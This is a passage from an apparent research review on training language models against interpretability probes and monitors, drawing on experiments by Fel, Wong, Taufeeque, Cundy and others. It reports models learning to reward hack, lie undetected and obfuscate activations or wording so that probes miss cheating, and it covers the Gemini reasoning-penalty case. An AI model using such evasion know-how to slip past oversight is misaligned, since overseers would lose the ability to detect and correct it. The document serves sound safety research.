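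The concept moves because the task still rewards using it. Goodfire's *intentional design*, an essay on using interpretability to shape training, warns against blocking one predetermined direction while the data keep teaching the concept. Fel and colleagues analyse this in a small linear network. They remove the concept's direction completely, which corresponds to an extremely strong penalty, and then continue training. Let $u$ be the concept's value in an input and $W_u$ the vector that the first layer adds to the activations for each unit of $u$. The next layer reads the activations with weights $w$, and $P$ removes the blocked direction. If $\delta$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ the learning rate, one training step changes $W_u$ by

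$$\Delta W_u = -\eta\,(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta u]$$

Right after the removal, predictions lack the concept, so the errors correlate with it and $\mathbb{E}[\delta u]$ is not zero. $Pw$ isn't zero either, because the next layer still reads other features through the remaining directions. The concept therefore starts to return at the first step. For example, if the loss is squared error, the concept is independent of the other features and its correct coefficient is 2, then $\mathbb{E}[\delta u]$ starts at −2. If $Pw$ has length 1 and $\eta$ is 0.01, the first step restores 0.02 of the coefficient, or 1% of what the removal took away.

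The formula also predicts that the concept returns along $Pw$, a direction that already carries useful features. If developers then block that direction too, they remove some of those features. In a deeper network whose layers add to a running vector, such as a transformer, training similarly pushes every layer before the removal to restore the concept.

### Birds and backgrounds

Fel and colleagues also studied the problem in DINOv2, an image model, which they trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. All 2,066 training images showed landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so the model could learn to predict the labels from either the bird or the background. The test images showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was only 51.6%.

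The researchers estimated a background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both land and water, and penalised the classifier for relying on it. Unlike a penalty on a probe's score, this one targets how much the answer depends on the background and lets the activations contain it. When the researchers kept the penalised direction fixed, accuracy on the worst group rose, but the network still shifted its encoding of the background to a different direction.

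Repeatedly recalculating the direction during training fixed this. With updates every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With updates only every 5,000 steps, the classifier's reliance on the background increased again between updates.

### The concept disappears from the layer

Once updates prevent the background from escaping to a new direction, training can still lower the penalty by removing the background from the activations. One penalty in the bird experiment shows how this happens. It multiplies two quantities and squares the result:

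$$\text{penalty} = (a\,m)^2$$

Here $a$ measures how strongly the classifier's answer responds to the background direction, and $m$ measures how much background the activation contains along that direction. If $a = 3$ and $m = 2$, the penalty is 36. Training can remove the penalty by setting $a$ to 0, which makes the classifier ignore the background, or by setting $m$ to 0, which deletes the background from the activation.

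With this penalty on the last layer, the average activations for land and water images of the same kind of bird merged, and even a refitted nonlinear probe no longer detected the background. The researchers then scaled down the part of the gradient that acts on $m$. The background remained readable below a critical strength, above which the old probe abruptly failed. A larger $\lambda$ lowered this critical strength. Blocking this part of the gradient entirely, which is the counterpart of detaching a probe's score, left the background information in the activations.

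In the simplest case, harmful texts have the activations $(2, 0)$ and harmless ones $(0, 0)$ before training, and both have $(1, 0)$ afterwards. Every probe at that layer then gives them the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. In a real model, it is harder to show that the distinction is gone, because a more flexible probe or another layer may still reveal it.

A bird classifier doesn't need information about the background, so deleting it is harmless. But deleting information about harmfulness from a language model could be a mistake because, as Fel and colleagues point out, a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it.

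### The concept becomes nonlinear

Information can also remain in a layer in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose harmful texts produce the activations $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$ equally often, and harmless ones $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$. Both groups average $(0, 0)$, so any linear probe $w \cdot z + b$ has the same average score, $b$, for both. Because the four points are symmetric, its AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever its weights. But a simple nonlinear formula separates the groups perfectly:

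$$z_1^2 - z_2^2 = \begin{cases} 4 & \text{harmful} \\ -4 & \text{harmless} \end{cases}$$

The next layer of the network can use this information too. A ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input if that input is positive and 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since $|z_1| = \text{ReLU}(z_1) + \text{ReLU}(-z_1)$. With four, the next layer can compute $|z_1| - |z_2|$, which is 2 for harmful texts and −2 for harmless ones, so a linear probe on that layer would work again.

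This is close to what happened in the bird experiment when Fel and colleagues used LEACE, a method that removes linear information by making the average activations of two groups equal. They applied it at the ninth layer while training the whole network. The old linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The land and water images had the same average activation but varied around it in different directions. Within two more layers, both linear probes worked again.

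LEACE is an intervention on the activations, not a probe penalty. When the researchers penalized reliance at the same layer, the old probe's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.0. The LEACE result therefore shows that a trained network can carry a concept nonlinearly, but not that penalties usually cause this.

A second experiment tested whether repeated refitting encourages a nonlinear code. Every few training steps, the researchers removed the current linear direction of an unwanted concept from a small network. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the concept's variation that a probe can predict, and the network's accuracy just after a fresh removal. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the concept and 0.652 without it.

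| Direction removed again | $R^2$ of a linear probe | Accuracy after a fresh removal |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20 steps or less often | 0.90 to 0.93 | about 0.50 |
| Every 10 steps or more often | at most 0.014 | 0.80 |

When the concept was removed infrequently, it returned in linear form each time, and removing it again also destroyed useful features. With frequent removals, the linear probe recovered almost nothing, but the network still performed nearly as well as it could with the concept, and a nonlinear probe recovered the concept with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The removal frequency that separates these two outcomes is not fixed. The table comes from a single run, and in a related experiment with five runs, removal every 20 steps was already enough for the nonlinear code to become dominant.

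This network stored roughly the product of the concept and other features of the input. For example, suppose harm and topic are each either +1 or −1. If a layer stores only their product, a linear probe finds no link to harm when averaged over topics. A later layer that also has access to the topic can multiply by it again and recover harm, because the topic squared is 1.

A nonlinear code develops more slowly than a linear one because it is useful only once later layers can decode it. When the researchers replaced the upper part of the network with a linear readout, a nonlinear probe still found the concept, but accuracy fell to 0.50. Weak nonlinear codes exist even in an untrained network, and training strengthens them when the network remains unable to encode the concept linearly.

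The theory behind these results assumes complete removal rather than a penalty of ordinary strength, and it treats the unwanted concept as independent of the other features. It explains how a concept can move or become nonlinearly encoded, but not how it can disappear. Fel and colleagues do not claim these three outcomes are the only ones. A concept could also spread across several layers or token positions, or depend on more complex combinations of features.

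### Five levels of monitoring

"Can a probe still detect the concept?" therefore has several answers, depending on how much of the original probe developers are willing to change. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels:

| Level | Monitor | What it can still detect | Keeps the saving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old linear probe, unchanged | A concept that the old direction still separates | Yes |
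| 2 | New linear probe on the same layer | A concept that has moved | Yes, after refitting |
| 3 | New nonlinear probe on the same layer | A concept in nonlinear form | Mostly, if the probe is small |
| 4 | Probe on another layer of the same model | A concept that is missing or hard to read at the old layer | Yes, after refitting |
| 5 | Another model that reads the input or output | Whatever that model recognises in the text | No, it needs its own computation |

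Levels 1 to 4 keep most of the saving because refitting the probes takes little work and is done only once. Libon and colleagues needed only 1,500 labelled answers to fit the probes in their harmfulness experiments.

A frozen copy belongs to level 5 because its weights no longer match the deployed model's. It is useful during training, but as a permanent guardrail it would have to process all the text again. Prasad and colleagues note that keeping both versions in use after training would double the number of parameters to host.

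Moving an old probe to a different layer may not help. If developers don't detach the score, the gradient passes through all the layers below the probed one and can change them too, so each may need a new probe.

The distinction between levels 1 and 2 matters most in practice. If a refitted probe has an AUROC of 0.97, the model still represents the concept, but the deployed guardrail runs the old probe until someone replaces it. To notice when the old probe has become less accurate, developers have to test it, with its old threshold, on labelled examples after each model update. They still need this test if they use a cascade, because the second stage checks only what the old probe escalates.

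### Outputs that the probe always misjudged

Training can also defeat a probe without changing any representation. Suppose a harmful answer in unusual wording has scored low from the beginning, and developers subtract the probe's score from the task reward, with $\lambda = 1$:

| Answer | Task reward | Probe score | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Harmful, in plain words | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
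| Harmful, in unusual words | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

At first, the model may write the third answer only once in a thousand attempts. But that answer earns the highest reward, so training makes it more likely each time it appears. The first part of the gradient is enough to do this, so detaching the score doesn't prevent it. Using a frozen copy doesn't either, since it gives the text the same low score every time. Fel and colleagues found that in long runs with a frozen copy, training pressure turned the answers themselves into long moralising passages that scored as harmless.

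A penalty based on the mean token score has a similar blind spot, because harmless padding dilutes the score of a harmful answer.

Refitting the probe on the original examples may not help, because they may not include the unusual wording. Libon and colleagues refit their probes on the same labelled answers throughout training, which lets a probe follow a concept as its representation in the model changes but adds no examples of new behaviour. To find what the probe misses, developers need new labels for the trained model's outputs, from people or from a model that doesn't share the probe's errors.

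## What happened when models were trained against their own probes?

In experiments, training language models against their own probes has lowered the probe penalty by making the unwanted behaviour rarer, by changing the activations, and by favouring outputs that the probe had always misjudged. Sometimes more than one of these happened in the same run. The outcome depended largely on how researchers used the probe's score in training, and on a term that many of them add to keep the model close to its starting point.

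### Keeping the model near its starting point

This term is called KL regularisation. It compares the probabilities that the trained model $\pi$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_0$, usually the model before reinforcement learning, give to the same outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of their ratio, and training subtracts a multiple of it from the reward $R$:

$$J = R - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

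The divergence is zero if each output has the same probability under both models. It grows as the trained model gives more probability to outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this divergence.

Suppose a model can either solve a task honestly or cheat, cheats 1% of the time before training, and earns $\Delta R$ more by cheating. The objective $J$ is then highest when the odds of cheating are $(0.01/0.99)\,e^{\Delta R/\beta}$, which gives these shares of cheating answers:

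| Extra reward for cheating | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no probe penalty) | 99.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 (the penalty removes 0.8) | 6.9% | 1.2% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, regularisation alone hardly limits cheating. Adding a penalty that removes most of the extra reward brings the share of cheating down to 6.9%. Without regularisation, the same penalty would not reduce cheating in the long run, because cheating would still earn slightly more reward. The regularisation term compares only outputs, so it limits changes in the activations indirectly at best.

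### Lie detectors in preference training

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers in which a labeller has marked the better one. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when labellers use a lie detector. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts the information in the prompt. Their detector was a linear classifier on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The simulated labellers preferred lies unless the detector flagged them, scoring an undetected lie 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

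If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average reward for a lie is $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$, which is less than the reward for the truth when $t$ is above one third. Even a poor detector should therefore produce an honest model, as long as training cannot separate the lies the detector catches from those it misses.

Some models trained with GRPO learned to lie without being detected. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those with the highest scores. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, over 85% of the trained model's answers were lies, and nearly all of them scored below the detector's threshold. When the detector caught more than 90%, lies stayed rare.

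Stronger regularisation also reduced lying. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of the answers were undetected lies when the regularisation strength $\beta$ was below 0.05, and the share of lies fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose.

DPO, a method that trains the model on fixed pairs of answers, kept the lie rate below 25% at realistic detection rates. The original Llama model lied in 22% of cases on the same test. Because the model doesn't write new answers during DPO training, it has little opportunity to find ones that escape the detector.

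The detector in this study always read the original model's activations, so the trained model evaded it by changing the text. Some of this evasion was shallow. In one run, 93% of the answers were lies, but many of them still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them while raising more false alarms. The results come from a single dataset, and real labellers are less predictable than the simulated ones.

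### Cheating on a coding test

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), including Cundy and Gleave, put the probe's score directly into the reward. Language models wrote short programs and earned a reward if a program passed a test shown in the prompt. If the test requires the answer 28 for the input 2, a program that returns 28 for every input passes without solving the problem. Such cheating arose naturally during training, and the researchers used hidden tests to detect it.

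The linear probe was trained on honest and deceptive conversations, not on code. After each answer, the software added a question about whether the answer was truthful, followed by the reply "Yes", and the probe took the activations at "Yes" as input. Training maximised the task reward minus both the probe penalty and the KL term.

To find out how a cheating answer had escaped, the researchers also ran the probe on the original model as it processed the same text:

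| Outcome | Program | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Solves the problem | Passes it | Passes it |
| Blatant deception | Cheats | Flags it | Flags it |
| Obfuscated activations | Cheats | Misses it | Flags it |
| Obfuscated policy | Cheats | Misses it | Misses it |

If the probe detects the cheating only in the original model's activations, training has changed how the model encodes it. If the probe detects it in neither model's activations, the text itself evades the probe.

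Obfuscated activations appeared with or without a probe penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a change of belief under ordinary reinforcement learning. Presumably, a model that has often been rewarded for dishonest programs no longer encodes them as dishonest. The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies, rather than obfuscated activations. The researchers argue that theory predicts this, because a probe score that is part of the reward has no gradient of its own through the activations.

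Models stayed honest when both the penalty and the KL term were strong enough, and they then performed about as well as models trained without the incentive to cheat. At a KL strength of 0.1, training with the probe reliably produced honest models. The published summary for the ICML conference uses firmer wording (high settings "reliably yield honest policies") than the one from the research organisation FAR.AI (they "can yield" them).

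Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that obfuscated activations may not be a big worry in reinforcement learning, but developers need to check for obfuscated policies. Their result is less reassuring for developers using a deployed guardrail, because the activations drifted even without a penalty.

Such drift doesn't always occur. In a preliminary check of models trained by reinforcement learning, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that the activations for each prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. These models had barely changed, so the check couldn't test whether a probe survives larger changes. How far activations drift probably depends on how much the training changes the behaviour that the probe detects.

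### Three tasks and ten runs of each

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda reported a larger set of experiments on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They built three tasks in which the model began cheating without being prompted to, and repeated each set-up with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

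Most of the experiments used a programming task in which the model could overwrite the function that tested its code. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The researchers counted a run as cheating if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones, or if correct answers had largely disappeared. By this measure, all ten runs without a monitor ended in cheating.

The researchers then deducted 3 points whenever a probe flagged an answer. They used a small attention probe, similar to those Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, and trained it on examples of deception from outside the task. In a test before the models were trained against it, the probe flagged 51% of cheating answers and 9.6% of the others. Most runs still ended in cheating, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained one.

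Wong and colleagues traced the evasion by running the probe on both the trained model's and the base model's activations for the same texts. At first, the cheating answers escaped the probe even on the base model's activations, so the probe's original blind spots were enough to explain the evasion. After cheating became dominant, the probe also began to score the same text lower on the trained model's activations than on the base model's, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37).

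The shift was concentrated around layer 22, the layer the probe read. Probes on other layers, which did not affect the reward, showed some drift at layer 18 and none at layer 9. The scores rose slightly at layers 27 and 35.

#### Errors that training can exploit

The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so the monitors' mistakes followed no pattern that training could exploit. At 90% and 70% accuracy, these simulated monitors prevented cheating and preserved performance at least as well as the real monitors, including real ones that were equally or more accurate before training.

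The 90% monitor worked because honest attempts scored more on average than cheating. A cheating answer earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them nine times out of ten, which leaves an average of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and earns an average of 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 points, or 1.25 after subtracting 0.3 for false alarms. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honesty. A monitor with random errors therefore removes the incentive to cheat only if the errors are rare enough, but even the 70% monitor did no worse than the real ones.

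External classifiers had exploitable errors too. When Wong and colleagues replaced the probe with a prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, the model being trained learned to evade it. On the first three seeds, the classifier's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other language models not used in this training also fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A second classifier may therefore provide little protection against evasion that a model has learned from the first.

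#### Dropping flagged answers

Developers can leave flagged answers out of the update instead of penalising them. The model then learns nothing from those answers, and a lower probe score earns no extra reward. In the programming task, this stopped the drift completely, but runs still ended with the model cheating in answers that the probe missed.

Even when the researchers used perfect labels to drop every answer that cheated, four of ten runs still ended in cheating. They counted an answer as cheating only if the program was wrong and passed by overwriting the test function. Some correct programs also overwrote it, as did some that failed anyway. The models kept learning from these answers, and overwriting became more common.

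Stronger penalties reduced cheating but increased drift. The share of the reward that came from the monitor correlated at −0.65 with the frequency of cheating and at −0.24 with the change in probe scores. In the strongest set-up, which used a penalty proportional to the probe's score and double the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that avoided the penalty.

#### A successful run with a damaged probe

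Training against a probe could suppress cheating and still make the probe worse at detecting it. In one run, the researchers set a low threshold, so the probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start. No cheating emerged, so every flag was a false alarm, but training lowered the scores until the probe flagged almost nothing. When the researchers tested the probe on cheating answers from other runs, it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training. A developer who looked only at the model's answers would not have noticed this decline.

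The researchers also trained a probe on the task itself, using answers from three runs that had ended in cheating. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, none ended in cheating and the activations did not drift. In runs with seven new seeds, the probe also suppressed cheating, but its scores for the same text fell by an average of 0.32, at least as much as with the simple probe.

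#### Medical answers and biographies

In the other two tasks, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis or by filling a biography with invented details. The simple probe penalty made no difference in either. Wong and colleagues then lowered the threshold, used easier training problems and dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. With these changes, wrong agreement fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level seen in training without the loophole, while accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Invented details fell by only 9 points, because the probe caught only about 30% of the false biographies that emerged during training.

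The probe in the medical task would be a poor guardrail. At the threshold that worked, it flagged 48% of acceptable answers in a test. During training, such false alarms waste data, but in a deployed system they would block users or send almost half the traffic to a second stage.

### A penalty that nearly ended cheating

The language-model experiments by Fel and colleagues, also from November 2026, had better results. They come from Goodfire, an interpretability tools company with a commercial interest in showing that training with probes works.

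In the Countdown task, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt contained only a range for the target. The exact number was in a separate file that the model was told not to open. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also learn to solve the task honestly. Without a penalty, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

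The researchers scored the activations in every attempt, compared the score with those of other attempts at the same problem, and subtracted the result from the reward. They tried three versions. One let gradients pass through the score, another treated the score as a plain number, and the third took it from a separate frozen model that read the text. All three nearly ended the cheating within about ten updates, and honest solutions eventually reached 96% to 98%. A penalty based on a random direction had no such effect, and dropping cheating attempts worked in only one of three runs.

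The improvement carried over to chess puzzles not used in training. Before training, the model opened a forbidden file containing the best move in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After Countdown training with a penalty, it opened the file in at most 0.4% of puzzles and solved 48% to 71% honestly.

The effect on the original probe differed across the three versions. Fel and colleagues measured the probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on forbidden actions and its accuracy on permitted ones. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over three seeds.

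| Probe after 150 updates | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Old probe, before training | 0.98 |
| Old probe, gradients through the score | 0.57 |
| Old probe, other versions | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Refitted probe | 0.97 to 0.98 |

When training passed gradients through the score, the model no longer cheated, but the old probe was hardly better than guessing. The refitted probe could still detect forbidden actions in stored examples, so the information had not disappeared. Even without these gradients, the old probe's error rate rose from 2% to at least 10%, a large increase for a guardrail.

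Fel and colleagues also used an internal signal to keep OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from learning to agree with users too readily (sycophancy) during DPO. They penalized how much the model's preferences depended on a sycophancy direction, not how often the direction appeared. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level, and the model kept the other benefits of the training. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refitted probe still separated the examples perfectly.

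### Harmful answers and lost safe ones

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues trained models to stop answering harmful requests by sending gradients through a probe. With a fixed probe, the activations quickly crossed its decision boundary, but the harmful answers continued. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer, and a newly fitted probe worked about as well as one fitted to the original model. However, the trained models rarely refused, and often treated a harmful request as if it meant something harmless.

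Fel and colleagues repeated this experiment and compared it with a reward based on a frozen copy's activations. They used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which others had removed the ability to refuse. The harmfulness score in the table runs from 0 to 1. The last column gives the AUROC of the probe fitted before training.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Safe prompts answered, separate set | Old probe |
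|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, gradients through the probe | 0.19 | 90% | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 81% | 0.85 |

The frozen copy almost eliminated harmful answers and largely preserved the old probe, but the models also refused more safe requests. The researchers considered only model versions that answered at least 80% of the safe prompts, and the Mistral version they chose answered exactly 80%. On safe prompts that weren't used to choose the version, it answered only 67%, compared with 91% before training. The paper describes this as a few more refusals, which understates a drop of 24 percentage points.

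Each setting in this test has only one seed, so small differences between rows may be chance. The effect of gradients on the old probe is better supported because it appeared in both models and in a controlled comparison. When the researchers added a penalty with gradients through the probe to a training objective that had used only the frozen copy, the old probe's AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. When they instead used the same probe's score as a plain reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, close to the 0.87 they measured after training without any harm penalty.

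Longer training made the damage worse. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the old probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

### Probes that reward corrections

In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues, also at Goodfire, used probes to reward good behaviour. One set of probes flagged probably false claims in Gemma 3 12B's answers. The model then decided whether to keep, retract or correct each claim, and a second set of probes scored the result. During training, the second set read activations from a frozen copy of the model.

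The whole system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the model making fewer false claims on its own after training. Successful corrections accounted for another 13 points. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The same probes and inserted corrections reduced false claims by roughly 31% in an untrained model.

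To test whether the reward probes still worked, the researchers had the trained model write 32 corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose the best. The probes chose about equally well whether they read the trained model or the frozen copy. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single seed and tests only how the probes rank corrections. A guardrail also needs its scores to stay on the same side of a fixed threshold.

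The reward did not use the probes that detect false claims. On the trained model, 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims. Before training, the main detection probe had an AUROC of 0.94, but this was measured on claims that another model had already marked out. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't show whether training weakened the probe.

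Prasad and colleagues suggest that, in their setting, learning the desired behaviour was easier than evading the probe, though they add that further training might change this. Computing rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 using a large language model with web search.

### Does a penalty in the reward move the activations?

Taufeeque and colleagues and Wong and colleagues disagree on this point. Both subtracted a probe penalty from the reward without sending gradients through the score. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the penalty gave training no incentive to change the activations and that the drift came from reinforcement learning itself. Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to push activations away from the probe. Their experiments differ in several ways:

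| | Taufeeque and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Include Gemma 3 12B and 27B and Llama 3 70B | Qwen3-4B |
| Probe | Linear, reads one word after an added question | Nonlinear attention probe, reads the answer itself |
| Penalty | Several strengths | Usually a fixed deduction as large as the reward for a correct program |
| KL strength | Varied, honest models at 0.1 | 0.001 |
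| Sign of changed activations | The probe misses a cheat that it catches on the original model | The average score for the same text falls |

The probes' training data are an unlikely explanation, because Wong and colleagues took their examples of deception from *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

The much weaker KL term gave Qwen3-4B more freedom to change, which may explain why its activations drifted so far from the probe, but it doesn't explain why the drift depended on the penalty. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them, the model was just as free to change and often still cheated, but its activations did not drift. If reinforcement learning alone had caused the drift, it should have appeared in these runs too.

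The two measures could also make similar results look different. Suppose a cheating answer scores 0.8 on the original model and the threshold is 0.5. If ordinary training lowers the score to 0.4 and a penalty lowers it further to 0.2, *The Obfuscation Atlas* classifies both cases as "obfuscated activations", while an average score difference would show the penalty's effect. The classification could therefore hide such an effect in the larger models, but it can't explain why Qwen3-4B showed no drift when flagged answers were dropped.

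The position of the probe may matter more. Wong and colleagues' probe reads the activations that the model uses to write its answer, and reinforcement learning changes those activations whenever it makes one answer more likely than another. If cheating answers that happen to score low on the probe earn more reward, training may strengthen whatever their activations have in common and so lower the scores of other cheating answers too. The probe in *The Obfuscation Atlas* reads a word that the software adds after the answer, so its score is less closely tied to how the model writes the answer. Neither study tests this explanation.

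How long a model trains under the penalty may also matter. In Fel and colleagues' Countdown task, cheating almost stopped within ten updates, leaving few cheating answers to penalise. The old probe lost some accuracy but still worked. In many of Wong and colleagues' runs, models kept cheating for hundreds of steps, and penalties also continued for a long time in the run where false alarms damaged the probe. But models in *The Obfuscation Atlas* also kept cheating under a penalty, apparently without this effect.

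The theoretical argument is inconclusive because it leaves out the side effects that each update has on the activations. These side effects could in principle raise the probe's scores as easily as lower them. In Wong and colleagues' runs, they consistently lowered the scores, mostly near the layer that the probe read, and more so under stronger penalties. This pattern remains unexplained. To find the cause, researchers could train one model against both kinds of probe at the same KL strength and compare the drift with that in runs without a penalty and runs with a random penalty.

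## Should one signal serve as both guardrail and training target?

Developers who have a probe that detects cheating can run it beside the finished model as a guardrail, or they can put its score into the reward so that the next model cheats less. Once the probe exists, the second use takes little extra work, so developers have a reason to do both. Researchers disagree about whether training on the score ruins the probe as a guardrail.

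### The case against

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes the best-known objection in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A model produces an output by some method, and developers inspect that method with a technique such as a probe. He argues that they should train only on the output. They need the inspection technique to detect misbehavior, and if they train on it, they are "training the AI to obfuscate its thinking".

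Zvi expects this to happen in stages. At first the model cheats and the monitor catches it. A little training pressure makes the model stop cheating, because that is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. More pressure eventually produces cheating that the monitor misses, which gets more reward but is harder for the model to discover. The early results look good, so they encourage developers to continue.

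In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for signs of cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Early in training, the model was more capable than one trained without the penalty and cheated no more often. Later, it kept cheating while its written reasoning looked harmless.

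Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The line appears in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a post that defends using interpretability in training only under special conditions and agrees that the practice otherwise deserves its bad reputation.

Zvi's rule allows guardrails, because a probe that blocks a request doesn't change the model's weights. The problem arises when developers use what the probe flagged to change the model or choose the next one.

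### The case for

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), Goodfire's Tom McGrath defends training on internals. He accepts that simple versions fail because the model learns to evade the probe, but argues that developers can avoid this by "not fighting backprop", meaning not blocking something that the training data keep reinforcing.

McGrath's example is a set of maths solutions written in pirate speech. Ordinary training on them improves the model's maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split each weight update into labelled parts, so developers could in principle keep the maths and discard the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate directions from the update doesn't work, because the model learns to encode pirate speech another way, but McGrath writes that other algorithms can separate the two.

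Critics reply that this works only as far as developers can label the parts correctly. If a harmful behavior comes from a part nobody understands, the selection leaves it in.

Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, add a reason why outputs alone may not be enough. Suppose a model screens job applications. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the model's score depends on it. That dependence is a property of the model's computation, so a training objective that targets it has to use the model's internals. In this simple case, developers could also test for the dependence by changing the gender in the résumé and checking whether the score changes. Such swaps are harder for concepts like flattery, which no single word expresses.

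### The case for finding out

Other researchers want experiments before anyone settles on a rule. Wong and colleagues, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, published their three training environments so that others can test when monitors fail.

One argument for allowing training on activations is that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what developers want. By convention, developers may train on a model's answers but should leave its written reasoning alone, and few have tried training on activations. Whether activations are more fragile than answers is an empirical question. Another argument is that probes are not yet dependable enough as auditing tools for a ban on such training to protect much.

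The main worry about such research is that companies will adopt the techniques before anyone knows whether they are safe. Some researchers think this is unlikely soon, because training software for the largest models is highly optimised and hard to change. Others reply that developers could run a probe over finished answers and add its score to the reward, which would take little engineering.

### Google's accidental penalty

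The closest case from an AI company's own training concerns written reasoning, not activations. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measurement | Change during training |
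|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | 61% less frequent |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | 26% more frequent |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Cheating had probably increased, but anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end, with those not mentioned in the reasoning rising from 11 to 46 and those mentioned falling only from 89 to 80.

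Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. This supports the explanation that the penalty removed the language, although the comparison is between two small runs.

The case resembles training against a probe in one important way. A penalty on a sign of cheating reduced the sign much more than the cheating. But there are differences between written reasoning and activations that limit the comparison:

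- **Directness.** The words of the reasoning are outputs, so reinforcement learning can make a revealing sentence less likely in a single step. If a probe's score is a plain number in the reward, activations change only as a side effect.
- **Need.** A model can often take a simple shortcut without writing about it. It is harder to take the shortcut without computing anything related to it, although the model may encode that information in a form the probe doesn't read.
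- **Repair.** Developers can refit a probe if the information has moved to another direction. If a sentence is missing from the reasoning, no better reader of the text can restore it.

The comparison is closest when a model evades a probe by changing its wording, for example when a frozen copy of the model scores the text. The penalty then also acts on words, and refitting the probe doesn't help.

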